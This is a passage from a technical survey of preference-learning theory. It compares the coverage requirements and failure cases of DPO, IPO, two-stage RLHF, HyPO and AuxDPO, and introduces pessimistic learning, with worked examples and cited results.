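The two regrets add up to 0.5 for every $q$, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more. Regret against the best response is never negative, so datasets that contain the rare response cannot offset this loss. Every learner therefore has an expected regret of at least $0.67\times0.25\approx0.17$ in one of the worlds. This holds even if the learner knows the baseline's value and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ exactly, and knows that only these two worlds are possible.

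A single comparison that includes the rare response helps only a little. Annotators prefer the rare response to the baseline 62% of the time in the good world and 38% of the time in the bad one, so a learner that relies on one label is wrong 38% of the time. Counting the datasets that contain the response raises the bound from 0.17 to about 0.23. To identify the world with 95% reliability, the learner needs a little over 40 comparisons that include the rare response, and developers would have to draw about 215,000 pairs to expect that many.

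More accurate annotation would not reveal whether a response missing from the data is the best one. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (2024) analyses noiseless comparisons, where a response that loses one comparison cannot be the best. Even in this setting, every response that never appeared in the data remains a candidate.

The policy that always gives the rare response has coverage $1/0.0001=10{,}000$. In general, the probability that $n$ pairs all miss a response with coverage $C$ is about $e^{-2n/C}$, so $n$ must grow in proportion to $C$. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, likewise interpret the coverage coefficient as the number of responses one must draw from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to get a high reward by chance. Kim and colleagues point out that such arguments do not show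 how fast the error falls once the sample is large enough to include the response.

Chen and colleagues prove a similar lower bound for multi-step tasks in which the learner knows the rewards but not where each action leads. No algorithm can reliably find a near-optimal policy in all such tasks unless the sample size grows in proportion to the optimal policy's coverage.

The problem is usually worse for language model data than in this example, because the standard setup draws a new prompt for each pair. Suppose each prompt has its own rare response, whose reward is unrelated to all the others. A single pair misses its prompt's rare response 99.98% of the time, and a new prompt has no pairs. The bound is about 0.25 per prompt, and adding more prompts does not lower it. Any improvement has to come from similarities between prompts or between responses.

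### Why held-out accuracy misses the failure

Developers often monitor training with a loss curve and with held-out preference accuracy, the share of unused comparisons in which the model favours the same response as the annotator. The loss curve is computed from the training data, so it is the same in both worlds when the rare response is missing from that data. The held-out pairs come from the same distribution as the training data. A set of 1,000 such pairs has an 82% chance of not including the rare response, in which case two fits that differ only on that response get the same score.

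An unlimited supply of held-out pairs would reveal a difference of only 0.005 percentage points in overall accuracy between a fit with the correct reward and a fit with the wrong one. The rare response appears in about one pair in 5,000, and on those pairs the correct fit predicts the annotator's choice 62% of the time and the wrong fit 38%. But in the bad world, a policy that follows the wrong fit and always gives the rare response loses 0.5 units of reward, the whole value of the baseline.

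Song and colleagues prove that a DPO policy can be accurate on the data distribution and still have a KL-regularized value of minus infinity, because DPO's loss does not measure the probability the policy places on responses outside the data.

Developers can detect part of the problem without new labels. If they sample from the trained policy and compare its probabilities with those of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, they may see that it now often gives responses that were rare under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. These probabilities do not show whether the change is an improvement. Finding out requires new labels, because someone has to judge the new responses.

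### What caution can still achieve

The lower bound measures regret against the best response. A policy that never gives the rare response has a value of 0.5 in both worlds, so it never does worse than the baseline. Its regret against the best response is 0 in the bad world and 0.5 in the good one.

When the data miss the rare response, a learner that minimizes its worst-case regret against the best response gives the rare response half the time, rather than cautiously avoiding it. Its regret is 0.25 in either world, but in the bad world its policy is worth 0.25 less than the baseline, even though the data covered the baseline almost perfectly. A single-policy guarantee rules out this gamble, but it is weak against a comparator with a coverage coefficient of 10,000. A learner therefore needs coverage of the comparator to compete with it, at least when nothing else is known about the comparator's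 responses, but can remain safe without that coverage.

The reward lost to caution also depends on the comparator. Under a KL penalty with $\beta=0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies the odds of a response by $e^5\approx148$. Even in the good world, the optimal regularized policy then gives the rare response only 1.5% of the time. That policy's $L_1$ coverage is about 3.1, and its expected reward is only 0.007 higher than the cautious policy's.

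Huang and colleagues ask whether overoptimization occurs because the data lack the necessary information or because algorithms use the data badly. In the two-world example the information is missing, but Chen and colleagues give a simple example in which the algorithm uses the data badly. A learner chooses between options worth 1 and 0 and observes their rewards directly, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. It has $N-1$ observations of the better option and one of the worse, and it picks the option with the higher average.

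The single observation of the worse option exceeds 1 about 16% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at least 0.075 at every sample size, and the exact value approaches 0.16 as $N$ grows. The data cover the better option almost perfectly, so the failure comes from the selection rule. A pessimistic learner, which lowers estimates based on few observations, would avoid this failure.

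### Can shared features fill the gap?

The two-world argument assumes that the reward of an unseen response could be anything. The main objection is that shared features can rule this out, as in Song and colleagues' example, where responses A, B and C have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The example also shows how DPO extrapolates. The data include only comparisons between A and B, and the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third.

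Song and colleagues intend C to be the best response, but the reward weights printed in the example, (10, 1), would make it the worst, with A, B and C earning rewards of 10, 5.5 and 1. The behaviour they describe needs weights of (1, 10), which give A, B and C rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. Annotators then prefer B to A 99% of the time.

DPO's loss depends only on the odds of B against A. But the policy shares its weights across responses, and the feature difference between C and A is exactly twice the difference between B and A:

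$$\phi(C)-\phi(A)=(-1,\,1)=2\,\big(\phi(B)-\phi(A)\big).$$

Any weight change that raises the log-odds of B over A raises the log-odds of C over A by twice as much. With $\beta=4.5$, an exact fit sets these log-odds to 1 and 2.

| Response | In the data | Reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes, usually rejected | 1 | 33% | 9% |
| B | yes, usually preferred | 5.5 | 33% | 24% |
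| C | no | 10 | 33% | 67% |

At every $\beta$, both compared responses lose probability, including the one that annotators preferred, while the optimal response gains probability even though it never appears in the data. The probability of B is the geometric mean of the other two probabilities, so it cannot exceed one third. Researchers had already seen DPO lower the likelihood of both preferred and rejected responses in real models. Song and colleagues argue that this is desirable when the data contain only suboptimal responses and the features allow correct extrapolation.

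By contrast, in Song and colleagues' simulation without shared features, DPO raised the average probability of the uncovered half of the responses. They drew the rewards uniformly between −10 and 10, so an uncovered response has a reward of 0 on average, while the best covered one has a reward of nearly 10. Moving probability indiscriminately to the uncovered half therefore gives up reward.

The comparisons do not guarantee that the total probability of uncovered responses rises, either. If each response has its own softmax parameter and training starts from a uniform policy, plain gradient descent never changes the parameters of uncovered responses, and their total probability falls. Without shared features, the direction of the change therefore depends on the parametrization and the optimizer, and it gives no information about the rewards of uncovered responses. In both of Song and colleagues'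 simulations, probability moves away from responses in the data, so someone who did not know the true rewards could not tell from that shift which policy had improved.

### What extrapolation has to assume

Extrapolation depends on realizability, which in this example means that the true reward is linear in the features.

Every reward function in the class that fits the compared pairs must also agree on the new response's reward relative to the old ones. In the linear case, the new response's features must differ from those of a covered response by a linear combination of the feature differences in the data. A response D with features (1, 1), used in place of C, fails this condition. The weights (1, 10) and (−10, −1) both put B ahead of A by 4.5, so they fit the data equally well. But D is the best response under the first weights, with a reward of 11, and the worst under the second, with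 a reward of −11.

Not every measure of feature coverage detects this problem. The comparisons determine the relative reward of C but not of D, yet Song and colleagues' coefficient is 10 for a policy that always gives C and only 8 for one that always gives D. This is because the coefficient uses the features themselves, while preferences depend on how features differ between responses. Kim and colleagues' covariance-based coefficient detects the problem. The two features add up to 1 for both A and B, so the data have no variance in that direction. They add up to 2 for D, so the coefficient is infinite for any policy that mixes D with A or B.

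Even when the comparisons determine the answer, extrapolation magnifies errors. If the fitted gap between A and B is off by 0.2, the gap between A and C is off by 0.4.

Having few features is not enough either. In the example with the rare response, a single feature could mark only that response. The reward would then be linear in that feature, and the lower bound would still apply. Foster and colleagues cite a result by Xie and others for an online version of DPO that keeps collecting feedback on its own samples. Even with a constant number of features, the feedback it needs can grow with the smaller of the coverage coefficient and $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the maximum reward. An algorithm that selects informative responses needs an amount of feedback that depends on the number of features and not on coverage, but a learner with a fixed dataset cannot select its responses.

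Whether real language models meet these conditions is an open question. Foster and colleagues note that the linear class includes sequence models in which only the last layer is trained, and cite some evidence that fine-tuning deep models works in a similar regime. This makes extrapolation more plausible but does not show that the true reward is linear in the model's features. Comparisons of A and B would be the same whether or not the linear rule holds at C, so developers who rely on the rule need a reason from outside the dataset to believe it.

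## Coverage requirements of DPO, IPO and two-stage RLHF

Song and colleagues proved in 2024 that DPO and IPO need all-policy coverage for their guarantees to hold, whereas two-stage RLHF needs coverage only of the policies within a certain KL divergence of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The theorems take $\mu=\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and bound regret in $J_\beta$.

### Probability that the DPO loss does not register

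Suppose one prompt has three possible responses and $\pi_{\text{ref}}=(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$, so the third response never appears in the data. Let $\beta=1$ and the optimal policy be $(0.75,\,0.25,\,0)$. The first two responses then have rewards of $\log 1.5\approx0.41$ and $\log 0.5\approx-0.69$, and annotators prefer the first 75% of the time.

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the difference between the log-ratios of two compared responses. Lowering both log-ratios by 0.1 therefore leaves the loss unchanged, but it multiplies both probabilities by $e^{-0.1}\approx0.905$ and moves the removed probability to other responses.

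| Policy | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Both log-ratios lowered by 0.1 | 0.679 | 0.226 | 0.095 |

About 9.5% of the probability moves to a response that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ never produces, so the KL divergence is infinite and $J_\beta=-\infty$. More comparisons would not help, because every policy of the form $(0.75c,\;0.25c,\;1-c)$ with $0<c\le1$ has the same DPO loss, including the one that produces the third response 99% of the time. The comparisons determine the odds between the responses they contain, but not their total probability.

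The cause is that Bradley–Terry comparisons determine rewards only up to an additive constant for each prompt. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt is harmless, but adding it only to the covered responses changes their rewards relative to the uncovered ones, and no comparison in the dataset constrains that difference.

Song and colleagues assume, in DPO's favor, that the normalized implicit reward is close to the true reward on responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ and no free shift. Preference data alone could not establish this. They then prove that whenever all-policy coverage fails, some policy meets the assumption and still has $J_\beta=-\infty$. In the example, the implicit reward is off by 0.1 on both covered responses, so $\varepsilon=0.01$. As $\beta$ shrinks, the same reward error moves more probability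 to the third response. At $\beta=0.1$, it lowers the log-ratios by 1 and moves 63% of the probability. Song and colleagues' construction requires neither arbitrarily large reward errors nor annotators who never disagree. An earlier counterexample by Xu and others allowed the former, and other counterexamples relied on the latter, which is impossible when rewards are bounded.

IPO has the same problem, even if training finds an exact minimizer of its loss with unlimited data. For the two covered responses, the minimizer sets the log-odds of the first over the second to $(p-\tfrac12)/\tau$, where $p$ is the chance that annotators prefer the first. (The printed proof has $p/\tau$ because it counts each pair in only one order, but the conclusion is the same.) With $p=0.75$ and $\tau=1$, the odds are 1.28 to 1, and the policy $(0.56c,\;0.44c,\;1-c)$ minimizes the loss for any $c$ between 0 and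 1. Song and colleagues conjecture that other offline methods that contrast preferred and rejected responses fail in the same way.

The infinite regret comes entirely from the KL term. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the policy in the second row of the table loses at most 0.11 in expected reward, which happens when the third response is as bad as possible.

### Why all-policy coverage is enough

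Song and colleagues also prove a positive result. Let $C$ be the all-policy $L_\infty$ coverage, and let $\varepsilon$ now be the mean squared error of the implicit reward differences on pairs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Then the regret of the DPO policy $\hat\pi$ is at most $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Writing $e(y_1,y_2)=\Delta_{r^*}-\Delta_{\hat r}$ for the error on a pair, the proof is

$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi^*,\,y_2\sim\hat\pi}\big[e\big]\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi^*,\,y_2\sim\hat\pi}\big[e^2\big]}\;\le\;\sqrt{C^2\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^2\big]}.$$

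1. The DPO policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so the regret decomposition from the first section applies.
2. An average is never larger than the root of the average square (Jensen's inequality).
3. A pair with one response from $\pi^*$ and one from $\hat\pi$ is at most $C^2$ times as likely as the same pair under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

In the three-response example, the last step fails because $\hat\pi$ produces a response that never appears in the data. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}=(0.90,\,0.09,\,0.01)$ instead, the step works with $C=100$, and an error of $10^{-6}$ on the data guarantees regret of at most 0.1.

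### What two-stage RLHF gains from unlabelled samples

The corresponding theorem for two-stage RLHF adds one assumption, that every reward model in the class gives scores between $-R'$ and $R'$. The policy that maximizes $\hat r$ minus the KL penalty then cannot move arbitrarily far from the reference. The reference policy pays no penalty and scores at least $-R'$. The learned policy scores at most $R'$ before its penalty. Since it does at least as well as the reference overall, its penalty is at most $2R'$, which gives

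$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\le\;\frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

The same argument with the true reward bounds the KL divergence of the optimal policy. The last step of the proof therefore needs the change of measure only for policies inside a KL ball, so Song and colleagues replace $C$ with the local coverage coefficient $C_{\varepsilon}$ at $\varepsilon=2R'/\beta$. In the three-response example, $\hat\pi$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\hat r/\beta}$, so the third response has probability zero whatever finite score the reward model gives it.

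Both theorems use the same fixed comparisons. Two-stage RLHF also samples new responses, but only the reward model scores them, so they add no information about human preferences. Its advantage therefore does not come from exploration, although Song and colleagues' title refers to "online data". RLHF uses the samples to estimate the KL divergence, which is an average over responses from the policy being trained and is most practical to estimate by sampling. If the policy in the table gives the third response 9.5% of the time, a batch of 128 samples contains about 12 copies of it, each with a very large log-ratio. DPO computes log-ratios only for responses in the dataset.

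A learner with unlimited computing power could get the same benefit without sampling, since it could use the model's own probabilities to compute the KL divergence of any policy. Song and colleagues show that discarding every policy with a KL divergence above $2R'/\beta$ and then minimizing the DPO loss over the rest has the same guarantee as two-stage RLHF. The gap between the methods therefore comes from regularization, and the lower bounds for a fixed dataset apply to both.

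### Does the separation apply to language models?

The counterexample relies on a response with probability exactly zero. A language model's softmax layer gives every token some probability, so every response has positive probability. All-policy coverage then holds formally, because there are finitely many responses up to a given maximum length, so the largest ratio is finite. Huang and colleagues assume positive probabilities, and in their statement of DPO, any policy that can give a response outside the support of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ has an objective of $-\infty$. On that definition, DPO never returns the bad policy.

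Song and colleagues could reply that a very small probability is nearly as harmful as zero. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the third response probability $10^{-10}$, the leaking policy has a KL divergence of 2.0. If that response has a reward of 0, the policy's regularized value is about −1.9, compared with 0 for the optimal policy. At a probability of $10^{-470}$, roughly one over the number of 100-token responses, the KL divergence is about 103. The convention in Huang and colleagues' definition does not help, because a response with a tiny probability is still inside the support. The loss on any realistic dataset will not include that response either.

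With positive probabilities, unlimited comparisons would eventually include the third response and remove the ambiguity. The remaining problem is finite data, which also affects two-stage RLHF. When $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives every response some probability, reward functions and optimal policies correspond one-to-one, up to a shift in the reward. If a reward model encodes the same error as a DPO policy, optimizing it exactly therefore produces that same policy.

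Suppose both methods overrate a response by 2 units of reward, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives that response once in 10,000 draws. The error adds only 0.0004 to the mean squared error on the data. At $\beta=0.1$, however, it multiplies the odds of the response by $e^{20}$, about 500 million, so both methods give that response almost every time. The KL penalty in two-stage RLHF doesn't prevent this, because the fitted reward is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

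Any remaining separation must come from the bound $R'$, which the theorem assumes for the reward model but not for DPO's implicit reward. Song and colleagues defend this by arguing that developers routinely clip or normalize reward scores, so the policy only receives bounded rewards during reinforcement learning, whereas no natural class of policies keeps $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ within a fixed range for every response. This is a fair description of practice, but a developer could also limit the log-ratio in DPO, and Jia and colleagues assume such a limit in their DPO theorem. Under that assumption, the KL divergence of the DPO policy is also bounded.

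The bound on the KL divergence is also weak at common settings. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.05$ it equals 40, which allows a policy to put 10% of its probability on a response that is $10^{174}$ times as likely as under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The exact RLHF solution has a lower cap on this ratio, $e^{2R'/\beta}$, but that is still $e^{40}\approx2\times10^{17}$. If true and fitted rewards both lie between −1 and 1, the regret decomposition limits the regret to 4 even when the reward model is useless. Improving on that limit with a coverage coefficient of $2\times10^{17}$ would require a mean squared error on the data below about $3\times10^{-34}$, which no dataset will achieve. For real models, then, both upper bounds in the theorems' comparison are too large to be informative, and the lower bound for DPO covers only the case of zero probability.

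The theorem shows that a policy with a good loss and an infinite KL divergence exists, but Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, remark that it is unclear whether DPO can output it. Plain gradient descent with a separate softmax parameter for each response does not find it, because it lowers the total probability of uncovered responses. In the three-response example, a tiny starting probability $\delta$ for the third response would fall to $0.87\delta$.

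Real networks share parameters across responses, so this calculation does not apply to them. A guarantee for DPO would require knowing which minimizer the optimizer selects, and the coverage theorems do not establish this.

### HyPO: a KL penalty on the policy's own responses

If the missing ingredient is a penalty computed on the policy's own samples, one can add it to DPO. Song and colleagues call the resulting algorithm hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It minimizes

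$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The weight $\lambda$ replaces the limit $2R'/\beta$, because $R'$ is unknown in practice. At each training step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of comparisons, samples new responses from the current model, and computes the log-ratio of each response's probability under the current model to its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the experiments, it samples two responses per prompt, then lowers the probability of the one with the higher log-ratio and raises the probability of the other. It does not train a reward model or collect new labels.

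In the three-response example, the KL penalty separates policies that have equal DPO loss. The third response has probability $10^{-10}$ under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the penalty is smallest when the policy gives it a probability of about $1.1\times10^{-10}$. The penalty also pulls the odds of the first two responses towards the reference odds, but only slightly when $\lambda$ is small.

Song and colleagues tested HyPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries and human comparisons of those summaries. They trained two Pythia models, which are small open language models, and had GPT-4 judge 600 of the resulting summaries. The figures are means over three random seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

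| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% (2.5) | 44.9 (1.3) |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% (2.4) | 27.1 (2.3) |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% (0.4) | 69.0 (3.1) |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% (1.9) | 49.0 (4.2) |

HyPO clearly reduced the KL divergence and kept it lower over five passes through the data, while the DPO model continued to drift. The gain in win rate is convincing for the larger model but less so for the smaller one, where it is under two standard deviations. Both methods used $\beta=0.05$, so the comparison does not show whether DPO would have done as well with a larger $\beta$.

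Probability-ratio coverage cannot easily explain the improvement. $L_1$ coverage is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, so a KL divergence of 49 implies a coefficient of at least $10^{21}$. The lower bound for DPO is much larger, at $10^{29}$, but a guarantee with either coefficient is useless. If staying closer to the reference helps, this is probably because the fitted rewards generalize better to nearby responses, and probability ratios do not measure that generalization.

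HyPO's results on general chat were mixed. Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons labelled by an AI model. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, HyPO scored 8.09 and DPO 7.75, but the original model had already scored 8.10. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a stronger model and corrects for length, HyPO won 30.7% of comparisons, DPO 28.4% and the original model 26.0%. HyPO also penalized long responses in this experiment, so the KL term may not account for the whole difference. HyPO took 18 hours to train, compared with 3 for DPO, because of the added sampling.

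On TL;DR, HyPO's win rate was still lower than those published for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for the second stage of RLHF. Both methods apply a KL penalty to samples from the policy being trained, so the penalty cannot fully explain PPO's advantage. Song and colleagues suggest that a separately trained reward model may generalize better than an implicit one. Later work has looked for similar explanations.

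### When the policy class does not contain the target

All the guarantees so far assume realizability. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and compares the policies the methods produce by their $J_\beta$. It assumes unlimited comparisons and exact optimization to remove the effects of coverage and sampling error.

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
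|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the optimal policy | The methods are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy class does not | Two-stage RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

One example produces strict gaps in both directions. It has three responses with rewards 1, 1 and 0, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is uniform, so no policy has a coverage coefficient above 3. In feature space, the response with reward 0 lies halfway between the other two.

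Suppose the policy class is linear in these features, so that its policies have the form $(e^{t},\,e^{-t},\,1)/Z$ and making one good response more likely makes the other less likely. In DPO, comparisons of the first response with the third raise $t$, and comparisons of the second with the third lower it by the same amount. The best fit is $t=0$, so DPO returns the uniform policy for every $\beta$. Two-stage RLHF recovers the true rewards if its reward model can represent them, and then optimizes over the policy class. At $\beta=0.1$, the best policy in the class puts nearly all its probability on one of the good responses and has a regularized value of 0.89, compared with 0.67 for DPO's policy.

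If the reward model is restricted to those features instead, and the policy is unrestricted, the reward model learns the same score for all three responses. Two-stage RLHF then stays at the uniform policy, which has a value of 0.67. DPO recovers the optimal policy, which splits its probability between the two good responses and has a value of 0.96.

The difference arises because DPO looks for the policy whose implicit reward best matches the preferences, whereas the second stage of RLHF looks for the policy with the highest value. The optimal policy does both, but if the policy class does not contain it, a policy can have a high value even though its implicit reward predicts some preferences badly. Shi and colleagues show that, in the linear-policy example, fresh labels on the model's own responses do not close the gap, even with a sampling rule designed for DPO.

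They also prove that the two methods return the same policy when the reward class is exactly the class of implicit rewards, even if both classes are misspecified. Their proof assumes that the best fit is unique, which is not true in the earlier three-response example. The result also helps explain the separation found by Song and colleagues, who bound the reward model but not the implicit reward and so compare two different classes.

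### When DPO makes the model worse

DPO can do worse than stay at the reference policy. Gopalan and colleagues give an example in which it lowers the expected reward below the reference policy's, even with unlimited, correctly labelled comparisons and a coverage coefficient of at most 3.

They show that DPO projects the true reward onto the set of implicit rewards that the policy class can express. It picks the implicit reward $r$ that minimizes

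$$\sum_{y,y'} n_{y,y'}\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\sigma(r^*(y)-r^*(y'))\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big),$$

where $n_{y,y'}$ is the number of comparisons between two responses and $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the true and predicted chances of preferring one of them. If the class contains the true reward, every term can be zero at once and the counts do not matter. Otherwise the counts determine which preferences the fit sacrifices.

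In Gopalan and colleagues' example, the responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1, the reference policy is uniform, and the policy class is again $(e^{\theta},\,e^{-\theta},\,1)/Z$. They prove the failure for large $\beta$, but one can also calculate the outcome directly at $\beta=1$.

| Policy | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Reward 1 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
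| DPO, nearly all pairs compare rewards 2 and 1 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs compare rewards 2 and 3 | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| Best regularized policy in the class | 9% | 67% | 24% | 2.42 |

When most comparisons are between the middle response and the worst one, DPO raises the probability of the middle response to fit them, which in this class lowers the probability of the best response. Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model returns the policy in the last row regardless of which pairs are most common. It also cannot reduce the expected reward in any class that contains the reference policy, because it can always return that policy unchanged.

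Gopalan and colleagues conclude that all-policy coverage is not sufficient for DPO. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the implicit reward is accurate on the data, because no policy in the class meets that assumption in this example. DPO also does harm here only if some pairs are overrepresented in the data. If annotators compare two independent draws from the uniform reference policy, as in Song and colleagues' setup, all pairs are equally common and DPO improves the model, though by less than it could. Datasets that developers filter or assemble from several sources may not be balanced.

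Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which needs no samples from the policy during training. It gives each response in the dataset an extra adjustable number $\delta(x,y)$, which it adds to the implicit reward in the loss, so the policy no longer has to explain every preference by itself. A constraint keeps these numbers from changing which policy is best:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=0.$$

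Adding such a $\delta$ to the reward does not change the direction in which a small step from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ raises expected reward. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, for large enough $\beta$, AuxDPO comes arbitrarily close to the policy that two-stage RLHF would find. Large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference, where this linear approximation is accurate. Developers often set $\beta$ to 0.1 or below, which the theorem may not cover.

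After training on UltraFeedback with AuxDPO, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 39.3% of questions on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before training. The theory does not fully explain this gain. A model of this size has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so the gradients in the constraint are probably linearly independent. If they are, enforcing the constraint exactly on the dataset would set every $\delta$ to zero and turn AuxDPO back into DPO. The practical version only penalizes violations, and its results depend on the strength of the penalty.

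### When the reward is simpler than the policy

Which of these mismatches is more common in practice? Developers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 system by Ouyang and others with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy, which would seem to favour DPO. But they argue that the policy has the harder function to represent. A reward model scores a finished response. A policy chooses one token at a time, so it must encode how good the possible continuations are. Writing $y_{\le t}$ for the text up to token $t$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by $e^{q^*/\beta}$, where $q^*$ equals the reward at the last token and

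$$q^*(y_{\le t})=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{\,q^*(y_{\le t},\,s)/\beta}\Big]$$

at every earlier one. This function mixes the reward with the behaviour of the reference model, so it can be complicated even when the reward is simple.

Shi and colleagues show what this implies for sample size in a task where the response has only two tokens. The reward for the first token depends on $k$ of its $d$ features. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, so its mean squared error on the compared pairs falls roughly as $k\log d/n$. The DPO policy has to represent $q^*$, which can depend on all $d$ features, so its error cannot fall faster than $d/n$. With $d=10{,}000$ and $k=20$, the DPO rate is about 54 times the reward model's, ignoring constants.

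Neither class is misspecified here, so this advantage would exist even if both methods eventually found the optimal policy. But it depends on a reward estimator that searches over small sets of features, which requires a lot of computation. For a practical estimator that only encourages sparsity, the proven error bound is of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. This is below $d/n$ only when $n$ is less than about $d^2/(k\log d)$, while the lower bound for DPO applies only when $n$ is on the order of $d^2$ or more. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, these ranges do not overlap, so the theorem does not separate the practical estimator from DPO. Ordinary reward-model training does not search for sparse solutions.

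Shi and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) match the direction of the theory's predictions. Two-stage RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers and used the true reward, while DPO did better when they restricted the reward model and trained the whole policy. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward, especially at the low end of that range. The experiments were small, with three seeds each, and used another model in place of human annotators.

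*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims that DPO's error is proportional to the amount of misspecification, while the error of RLHF with a large enough reward model is proportional to the square of that amount. Even if this holds more widely, it concerns what a policy class can express and does not predict how either method behaves on responses missing from the data.

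## Pessimism: discounting what the data do not support

DPO and two-stage RLHF both treat the fitted reward as exact. A pessimistic method accounts for error by giving each policy a lower confidence bound, a number that the policy's true value exceeds with high probability, and returning the policy with the highest bound. When the data cover a policy poorly, its bound lies far below its estimated value, so an overestimated reward alone is not enough for the policy to be chosen. Pessimism therefore lets a learner rely on single-policy coverage instead of all-policy coverage.

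### Why only the comparator's uncertainty matters

Let $\hat J(\pi)$ be an estimate of a policy's value. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its error is at most $w(\pi)$ for every policy in $\Pi$ at once. The pessimistic policy $\hat\pi$ maximizes $\hat J(\pi)-w(\pi)$, and so

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)-\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-w(\hat\pi)\big]\;\le\;J(\pi^*)-\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-w(\pi^*)\big]\;\le\;2\,w(\pi^*).$$

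The first inequality replaces the learned policy's value with its lower bound. The second holds because $\hat\pi$ maximizes the lower bound, and the third because the estimate for $\pi^*$ is off by at most $w(\pi^*)$. The final bound does not depend on the uncertainty about $\hat\pi$. The proof does not require $\pi^*$ to be optimal, so the bound holds simultaneously for every comparator.

For a greedy learner, which maximizes $\hat J(\pi)$ itself, the same steps give only the bound $w(\pi^*)+w(\hat\pi)$. This learner tends to pick a policy whose estimated value is too high, so $w(\hat\pi)$ may be the largest width in the whole class. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) makes the general point that a pessimistic learner's suboptimality comes only from underestimating the comparator. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) applies the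 same argument to measures of risk instead of averages.

Suppose annotators compare two candidate responses with a fixed baseline response. They see A 1,000 times and B only twice.

| Response | Wins against the baseline | Estimated win rate | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 of 1,000 | 60% | 57% |
| B | 2 of 2 | 100% | 22% |

The greedy learner picks B and the pessimistic learner picks A. If B is no better than the baseline, it still wins both comparisons a quarter of the time, and the greedy learner then loses A's advantage of 0.41 units of reward. Its expected regret is therefore about 0.10, however often annotators see A. The same failure occurs in Chen and colleagues' example of an option with a single lucky observation. The pessimistic learner avoids this failure because two comparisons cannot raise B's lower bound above 22%.

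If B actually beats the baseline 90% of the time, the pessimistic learner gives up 1.8 units of reward by choosing A. This loss is consistent with the theorem because the comparator is now B, whose width is large. Six wins in a row would raise B's bound to 61% and reverse the choice.

### Linear rewards and the confidence ellipsoid

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, brought this principle to preference data. They assume that the reward is linear, $r(x,y)=\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$, with $d$ known features, and fit the weights by maximum likelihood. The comparisons determine the weights well only in directions in which the compared responses differ. The matrix

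$$\Sigma_{\mathcal D}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\phi(x_i,y_i^+)-\phi(x_i,y_i^-)\big)\big(\phi(x_i,y_i^+)-\phi(x_i,y_i^-)\big)^\top$$

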